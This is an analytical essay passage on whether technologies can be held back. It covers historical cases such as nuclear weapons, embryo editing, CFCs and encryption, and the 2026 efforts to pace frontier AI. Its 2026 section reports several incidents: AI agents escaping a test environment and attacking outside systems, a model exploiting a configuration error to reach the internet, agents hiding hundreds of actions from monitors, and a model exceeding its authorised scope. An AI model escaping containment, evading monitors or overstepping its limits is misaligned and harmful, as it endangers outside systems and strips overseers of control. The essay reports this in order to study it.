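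Most of these conditions hold for AI today. Companies can take each other's customers, and governments fear falling behind. Barnett and colleagues give a good reason why competition would favour full automation over tools that help workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand. If people still have to do 5 per cent of the work of making a product, machines can raise output per worker at most twentyfold. The more of a job machines can do, the more a company gains by automating the rest.

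But this applies only to jobs where human workers slow production. A country can require its judges and members of parliament to be human without slowing its factories. Competition could therefore lead to the automation of most of the economy and still leave people governing it, unless slow human decisions become a disadvantage too.

Drago hopes that tools for workers can win in the market. Such tools have more individual customers than there are companies that want to automate, so their makers would learn faster and their costs would fall sooner. The weakness of this argument is that tools for workers and products that automate their jobs can use the same underlying AI models, so a model that improves by helping programmers also gets better at replacing them.

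### Whether the claim about bans can be tested

Barnett and colleagues first make a claim about technology in general, but when they discuss bans they limit it to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages. This lets them set aside nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, which they think would take decades or centuries to produce benefits. Drago objects that this makes the claim impossible to disprove, because whenever people give up a technology, defenders of the claim can say that its advantages were not large enough.

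A narrower claim can be as good as a broad one, provided that people can tell in advance which technologies it covers. Nuclear weapons would have qualified before anyone built them, because physicists could estimate their power. Cloning is more of a problem for Barnett and colleagues, because if its advantages would take a century to appear, no ban on it could count against their claim until then. They could make the claim testable by saying how large and how quick an advantage has to be, and how long a ban would have to last to prove them wrong. They specify none of these for full automation, and they give no date for it.

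They also count a ban as a failure even when it worked in some places for a long time. One of their examples is the printing press, which Catholic monarchs tried to control and which helped Protestantism spread. The press did reach everyone in the end, but censors and the Inquisition kept Protestantism marginal in Spain and Italy. In Istanbul, nobody printed books in Turkish until the late 1720s, almost 280 years after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about how much of that delay was due to a ban.

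### Whether people will learn to coordinate

Jan Kulveit, who studies how people could gradually lose influence to AI, objects to the argument's assumption that humanity's inability to act together is permanent. He grants that humanity is not well coordinated now, but he thinks it is becoming more able to act deliberately, and that a civilisation that could do so could choose among the technologies open to it. He describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people making human labour worthless.

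His logic is sound, because the pressure in Dafoe's account comes from rivals, and rivals feel less of it when they can make agreements and check that they are kept. Dafoe himself says that if all countries could coordinate, they could limit their use of AI to what they knew was safe.

Barnett and colleagues could reply that better coordination has mostly produced stronger competitors. The bureaucracies and standing armies on their list of similarities helped people within a society act together, and both the Aztecs and the Spanish used them for conquest. Kulveit's argument depends on coordination between rivals, which has usually been much harder. He offers little evidence that it is improving and no estimate of when it will be good enough. If the improvement takes a century, it will come too late for a technology that arrives in the next few decades.

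### Why a delay can matter

*Water Above the Ocean* concedes more to Barnett and colleagues than any other reply, and is also the most damaging to their argument. Keller agrees that technology largely determines what a society is like, and cites research finding that rice-farming and wheat-farming societies differ because rice farmers have to share irrigation and wheat farmers do not. But Keller denies that this makes present choices unimportant. In Keller's analogy, water runs downhill, but much of it is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years.

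Keller's example of people who resist the current is the Amish, a Christian community that does without much of modern technology. The example is weak because their country's other citizens supply its army and most of its wealth, so the Amish never have to compete with a foreign power. Keller's comparison with the British Empire is better. Britain was bound to lose its colonies eventually, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. These countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the way they became independent mattered. It does show that saying only that the colonies became independent leaves out most of what their people would have wanted to know.

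Barnett and colleagues could say that they only claimed to describe the future "to a first approximation", which is defensible as a claim about the long run. If computing keeps getting cheaper, rivals keep competing, and machines become able to do most jobs at a lower cost than people, someone will probably build such machines and others will follow. But the essay also says that people's choices now will hardly change the order in which they develop technologies or how they do it. Historical evidence supports this only over very long periods.

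The stronger claim also conflicts with the essay's last step, that people can hasten full automation or leave it to others. If people can change when automation arrives, they can also change which technologies arrive before it. Suppose full automation is ten years away and a reliable method of predicting how AI systems will behave is twelve years away. Delaying automation by three years would put the method first, unless the delay also slowed research on the method. Dafoe doubts that such gains are often large, because companies need safe products and will pay for some of this research anyway. He suggests that without people who cared about safety, reinforcement learning from human feedback might have arrived two years later, which is as long as the gap in this example.

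Speed also changes what happens to people during the transition. Suppose everyone works for 40 years, so that a quarter of all workers retire each decade. If machines take over every job at a steady pace over 40 years, employers can avoid dismissing anyone by not replacing people who retire. If the takeover takes ten years, three-quarters of workers lose their jobs before retirement. Young people find no work in either case, but in the slower one governments have decades to arrange another way for them to live.

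Some people who want to slow AI down accept much the same endpoint as Mechanize. Rodriguez and Cox's July 2026 podcast episode is about a plan for a deliberate slowdown. Even under this plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan's supporters want the extra time to spread the power that comes with the technology more widely and to keep the transition reversible.

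Keller acknowledges that a delay would also do harm. Children will die of diseases that faster progress could have cured, and people will die in crashes that self-driving cars would have avoided. Whether a delay is worth these deaths depends on how people use the time. Three more years without safety research or a plan for people who lose their jobs would only postpone the transition and its problems.

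## Four attempts to hold back a technology

Barnett and colleagues claim that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming advantages. Governments have made many such efforts, so we can check the claim against them. A banned technology may stay rare because the ban worked or because few people wanted it, so each history below covers what people expected to happen without action, what they did, what followed, and what else could explain the outcome.

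### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, explained that he kept trying because he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Hannan, in *How we learned to stop worrying and love the Bomb*, quotes this warning without that condition. Kennedy also said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear powers. He was defending his pursuit of a treaty, so he had a reason to choose an alarming figure.

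That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The United States also promised to defend its allies, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. Kennedy was already considering something similar in 1963, when he described a proposed NATO nuclear force as a response to a need Europeans had raised.

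By 1975 there were at most seven nuclear-armed states, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which had tested one device. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* lists nine at the start of 2026, with about 12,187 weapons in total. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

Policy does not explain the whole gap between warning and outcome. Hannan mostly credits American efforts to deter enemies and reassure allies, but he also writes that 186 of the world's 195 states are technologically unable to make a warhead. States without that ability would not have needed restraining. He can't mean this figure literally, because he later names Japan, South Korea and Poland among the countries that might now want their own weapons.

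The best evidence that policy mattered comes from countries that began nuclear weapons programmes and then stopped. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned secret programmes after heavy pressure from the United States, which protected them. Sweden had no formal ally and gave up its programme in the 1960s, partly because the money would have come out of its conventional forces. American pressure and security guarantees therefore probably kept several states from building the bomb, though fewer than the difference between nine and 25.

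All this limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. Nobody prevented its invention, and the one serious attempt to hold back the science was meant to keep it from Germany. From 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues outside Germany to keep their results on nuclear fission secret. Enrico Fermi did not publish his finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite and chose heavy water instead, which was scarce. Secrecy probably slowed Germany down, but Szilard and Fermi meanwhile helped build the bomb in the United States.

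The limits also need constant upkeep. Hossain (2026), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*, reports that a few states refused to compromise on their security strategies around the treaty's review conference, which closed in May. SIPRI researchers told the German broadcaster DW that more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for defence.

Iran may be the next test. According to *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026), a hardline Iranian party argued in autumn 2026 that recent wars had shown the country needed nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports that the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints the Supreme Leader, also called for leaving the treaty. The foreign minister said Iran remained a member. The United States and Israel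 had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, but the attacks have strengthened the case of Iranians who want them.

### Human cloning and gene editing

After researchers in Scotland produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, many people expected a human clone within a few years. In 1998, the American physicist Richard Seed announced that he would open a cloning clinic. Dozens of countries then banned reproductive cloning, though the US Congress never did, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

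The bans are only one possible reason that nobody is known to have cloned a human. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. When Chinese researchers first cloned monkeys by the same method, in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 females, and two infants survived. Barnett and colleagues write that human cloning became feasible about a generation ago, but nobody has yet shown that it would be safe enough for a doctor to try. Parents would also gain no obvious advantage from having a clone instead of an ordinary child.

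Heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations, is a better test because somebody broke the rules. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime. Nobody has confirmed a birth from edited embryos outside his experiment.

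Each year for roughly a decade, the United States Congress has attached a passage of about 100 words to spending bills, barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). The Broad Institute, which licenses patents on two of the most precise editing methods, also forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans.

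But few couples need the technology, because they can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, and a child must inherit two to fall ill, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease. The chance that four embryos all have it is 1 in 256. Testing cannot help if both parents have two faulty copies, because every embryo will inherit the disease. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, describes those who would benefit from the technology as a fraction of a fraction of a fraction. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass on a disorder to every embryo.

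Embryo testing works less well in practice than in theory. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a New York couple who got one healthy embryo from several rounds of fertility treatment and then lost the pregnancy. They have given three affected embryos to Origin Genomics, which is testing gene editors and hopes its data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. Preventive, in San Francisco, is working towards the same goal.

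Other entrepreneurs have considered going abroad. One of them, Max Berry, told a meeting in 2025 that a well-funded company could probably implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months, according to Undark. Three scientific and industry bodies estimated that it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. They called for a ten-year moratorium and repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

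Gene editing in embryos has improved since 2018 but is still unreliable. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes an experiment in which researchers changed every target copy of a gene in some embryos. They also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, and some embryos contained a mixture of differently edited cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could miss such errors.

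People disagree about how large the medical benefit would be. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin Genomics, told NPR that the technology could help hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases. Her figure counts people with these diseases, not couples whom embryo testing cannot help. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, told Undark that editing should start with those couples but, if it proves safe, could later help others who produce few embryos. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) lists lack of medical need as the first of its three reasons for a moratorium. Berry, who favours editing, also saw little medical benefit in it, and one of his slides called it "Only for Enhancement".

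But traits such as intelligence depend on many genes, and nobody has shown that editing embryos can improve them. If the medical need is as small as Smith and Hunt think, the bans have faced only weak demand, and we can learn little from their success about what would happen if parents could buy a clear advantage for their children. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that some parents would then reluctantly edit their embryos because others had.

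### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1985, eleven years after scientists first warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, a British team reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues later simulated what would have happened without controls. They assumed CFC production would grow by 3 per cent a year, or tenfold in 78 years. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers.

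Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to stop making them by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch, and members restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually did.

Production of the chemicals covered by the original controls has fallen by about 99 per cent. Because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, the ozone layer recovers slowly. By 2022 the concentration of ozone-destroying gases over the middle latitudes had fallen about halfway back to its 1980 level. A United Nations assessment that year projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

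The simulation probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved, since people had already begun to cut CFC use before it. In the 1970s many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. World production fell for several years but was rising again by the mid-1980s as other uses grew.

Industry had little reason to develop substitutes until governments acted, so a more common explanation, that the treaty was easy because substitutes existed, is only partly true. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The prospect of a ban therefore helped to produce the substitutes that made the ban affordable. Some of them turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in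 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

Compliance was unusually easy to check because cheating could be detected by measuring the atmosphere, without entering a factory. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### Strong encryption

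Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s, ordinary computers could do this well enough that no government could break the encryption, and American officials expected that spies and criminals would soon use it.

United States export rules had long treated encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally sell software abroad only with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key by trying possible keys on spare computers for eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

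In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which gave telephones strong encryption. Two federal agencies each held half of every key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. A year later the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get the encryption without giving the police access. The chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the data that police needed, so a user could forge that data by trying at most 65,536 values. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1996.

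The export controls lasted a little longer. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. His supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

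Barnett and colleagues fairly cite this as a failed attempt to stop a technology, but they overstate how hard the government tried. They mention the prosecution of developers and mandatory backdoors, but prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and never charged him, and the Clipper backdoor was voluntary. Americans could use strong encryption within the United States throughout. The controls also failed partly because software companies wanted foreign customers and judges had begun to treat source code as a form of speech.

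A stricter American law might have delayed the spread longer, but it could not have stopped programmers in other countries. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, deliberately weakened encryption.

### The four cases compared

| | Advantage | Substitutes | Who had to hold back | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
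| Nuclear weapons | Large and quick | An ally's protection, for some | A few dozen capable states | Fairly easy for large plants and tests | Invented, but spread slowly |
| Cloned or edited babies | Small so far, and slow | Embryo testing, donors, adoption | Many clinics and laboratories | Hard | One known breach |
| CFCs | Moderate and quick | Good, once regulation was likely | A few dozen manufacturers | Easy, from the air | Almost eliminated |
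| Strong encryption | Large and quick | None as secure | Anyone who could copy a file | Almost impossible | Controls failed |

None of these cases involved everyone giving up a large, quick advantage that had no substitute. That fits Barnett and colleagues' claim, but four cases are too few to support it strongly. Encryption offered a large advantage and also had features that would have made any control difficult, so we can't tell which mattered most in the failure to control it.

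Nuclear weapons are the most important case, and Barnett and colleagues call them a better test than nuclear power. The bomb supports their claim that a technology offering a large advantage won't be forgone, if forgoing it means that nobody builds it. But South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden are counterexamples to the stronger claim that every state able to gain such an advantage will take it. The difference matters for safety because nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight each other, while 25 would form 300.

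The successful efforts also worked largely by changing incentives. A state under American protection already had much of the security its own bomb would have provided, and it risked losing that protection if it built one. A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing trade. Barnett and colleagues may be right that incentives decide which technologies people adopt, but in these cases governments deliberately created some of those incentives.

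### Technologies that people declined

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who led the AI Impacts study of sudden jumps, argues that restraint is much more common than people suppose. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Her medical example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium linked to about 500,000 deaths a year. She says American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

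She also doubts that economic forces are as strong as believers in inevitability assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for a narrower kind of case. Someone must have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and declined it because of harms that would not fall directly on them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three cases that the group has investigated:

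| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics committees |

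In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to a disease, which shows much faster whether the vaccine works.

One objection is that the technologies on such lists have little value, so people could easily do without them. Grace partly anticipates this by saying that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may simply not be useful. AI Impacts' trillion-dollar figures are large enough to answer the objection for society as a whole, but they do not show that the people who made the decisions gave up anything like that much. Members of an ethics committee get none of the money that a faster vaccine saves, and people will blame them if a volunteer dies. Similarly, much of the benefit of geoengineering would go to countries that had not paid for it.

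Nuclear power has the opposite problem: its benefits go to the country that builds it, but they are modest. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987. If it had borne the whole estimated loss, that loss would have been less than half a per cent of its present yearly output. The estimate also depends on Italy having other sources of electricity, so this case fits the exception for technologies with substitutes.

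The lists may miss successes as well. A bomb programme that a government quietly drops, or an experiment that a scientist decides not to propose, leaves much less evidence than a ban that fails. Maas, who studies the history of technological restraint, has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. For now, the lists show that people often decline technologies that would benefit society, but contain much less evidence of people declining ones that would have made them rich or their country dominant.

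### What carries over to AI

People expect large and rapid advantages from advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons and encryption. A commenter on the forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* contrasts AI with nuclear power, arguing that politicians will find it harder to support strict rules on AI because a company can train and release a system within a year and may recover the cost within a few more.

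An AI model looks easier to control during training than after release. Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. These are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. But the finished model is a file, and once someone publishes or steals it, others can copy it as easily as PGP. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a ban would probably have to restrain more people over time.

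Substitutes exist for some uses of AI. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins can help drug researchers without being able to run a company. No such substitute would satisfy a company that wants to automate every job, or a government that fears a rival's superintelligence. Governments could offer something like an alliance, in which countries that hold back get a share of the benefits and protection from those that do not. No government has made such an offer, which would need to be as credible as the American guarantee to South Korea.

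Countries agreed to the ozone treaty after scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer. AI has already caused some harm, but the disaster that worries people most has not happened, and those who fear it think proof would come too late to prevent it. Grace argues that a superintelligence likely to destroy the world would be worthless even to its makers, so anyone who understood the danger would have no reason to build it. In her view, the pressure to build it comes from people who think they can control it or who do not expect to suffer the consequences. Convincing them of the danger could therefore achieve much of what a ban would, but that requires evidence they will accept before the machine exists.

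Limiting the spread of AI may also protect people less than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons did. Several countries have had nuclear weapons for decades without using them in war, because having them does not force a country to use them. If the main danger of AI is widespread misuse, keeping the most capable systems in a few hands would help in a similar way. But if one uncontrollable superintelligence could do irreversible harm, restricting its development to nine countries would not be enough.

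## The attempts to slow frontier AI in 2026

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, and most attempts to slow it in 2026 came from the companies that build it. But on 24 February, Anthropic revised its safety policy to drop a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

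A company that stops alone may lose its position without slowing anyone else. To avoid this, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, proposed a coordinated pause in June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies would be able to check that their rivals had slowed down and that nobody was using the pause "to jump ahead in secret".

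On 28 July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signers thought no single company or country could slow AI down alone.

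### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI did slow down alone, but only in part, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked other companies' systems. It paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

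Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader but even shorter. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During the pause, it strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI now barred internet access during training.

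The same Straits Times report describes an earlier review in which METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. But by 26 November OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

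### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the July attack showed what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

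Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from models too weak to show it. He thought extra time had become more valuable by 2026 because researchers could now study that behaviour in the models they had. He wanted "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

His plan has three steps, which affect the pace in different ways.

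- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts much the same access as its employees. This does not slow anything directly. It lets a company prove that it is keeping its promises, which makes it safer for a rival to make similar ones.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would slow the frontier itself, but some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
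- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Without these, a slower West could simply fall behind.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices in October. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

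On 30 November Amodei went further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and that he proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

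OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Reece (2026) notes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should become. OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on a capability limit that can rise as safety methods improve. They favour judging how close a model is to the limit by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next word of a text.

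Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's plan would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. Both plans were still only proposals in early December.

An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, helps to show how far this had got. It describes four ways to stop work when a model proves dangerous:

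| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work |
| Companies agree to pause under set conditions | OpenAI had proposed something similar |
| One auditor tests several companies' models, and all of them pause if any fails | METR had examined both companies, but its role was to check and report |
| The law requires tests and pauses | Amodei had outlined a law |

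Only the voluntary arrangement had stopped any training.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the document is not legally binding, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

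None of this limits how fast a company may improve its models. An auditor might find problems that delay a company, but one that fixes them quickly could go as fast as before. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the companies had publicly asked for more than this only weeks earlier, and that every signatory already had similar controls.

The accord set no deadlines, but some have since been agreed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal team by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. It is too early to say whether they have complied.

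Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole. The accord does leave that question open, though her company sells such audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may carry them out.

The government had already shown that it could compel AI companies to withhold models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. These interventions controlled access to finished models but did not control the training of new ones.

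### Reasons not to slow down

Trump rejected Amodei's call mainly because he sees AI as a race between countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that his administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal laws and prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing".

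The strength of the argument about China depends on how far ahead the United States is. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and then works at half speed for a year while China continues as before. The United States makes six months' progress and China makes twelve, so the lead shrinks to two months. If the United States had started four months ahead, it would end the year two months behind.

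That calculation assumes that Chinese companies do not depend on American work. If they learn partly by copying American models, slower progress in the United States will slow them down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says Amodei also wants to protect the American lead by restricting chip sales to China and acting against the theft and copying of models. Thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes.

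But protecting the American lead makes a global agreement harder. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. China has less reason to slow down if the United States is trying to keep it behind. Amodei's plan requires the United States to put enough pressure on China to protect its lead while building enough trust to reach an agreement, and he has not shown that it can do both at once.

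Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had a different reason. He implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay shows that a company can act when it finds a problem in its own model. Relying on companies to act alone does not help if one misses a problem, or finds it and releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to release its own.

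Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that leading companies want safety rules as a "moat" that keeps smaller competitors out. Large companies can afford auditors and security teams more easily than small ones. But his objection applies less to the 14-day wait, which burdens Anthropic and not its competitors. Ferguson's agency is also investigating several of the leading companies under existing law.

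### Critics who want more

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, whereas Amodei proposes to slow down a little. Häggström first pictured Amodei slowing to 50 kilometres an hour, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

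The analogy is fair only if there is no way to avoid the edge except stopping. Amodei believes that people can learn to build AI safely while they build it, so he thinks slowing down also reduces some of the uncertainty. Thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it, or how Anthropic would find out in time if he were wrong.

Häggström's argument about the size of the delay is stronger. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If Anthropic lost all this help for 14 days, it would lose about a week of progress. In practice it would lose less, because researchers could keep using the previous model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set progress back by at most 30 to 45 days for each new frontier model.

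The wait would matter much more if AI began to build its successors very quickly. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast training became, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six. The rule is therefore more a safeguard against future runaway self-improvement than a way to slow current AI development, and Amodei describes it similarly.

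Even as a safeguard, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is short. Häggström supposes that AI might need only six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei said he wanted. By Amodei's own standard, the law might therefore be enough, but Anthropic's rule is not.

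Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that these promises are hard to check. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and Anthropic decides which uses of a new model count as safety work and are therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had mentioned the delay to pretraining in October, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The blog accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders have no independent record of how long it lasted.

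Other critics would regulate risk instead of speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors could enforce a limit, such as a 1 per cent risk per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. This would let safe work continue at full speed. However, a company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 per cent, and nobody yet knows how to measure such a risk to within 1 per cent.

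### Delayed releases, delayed training and slower progress

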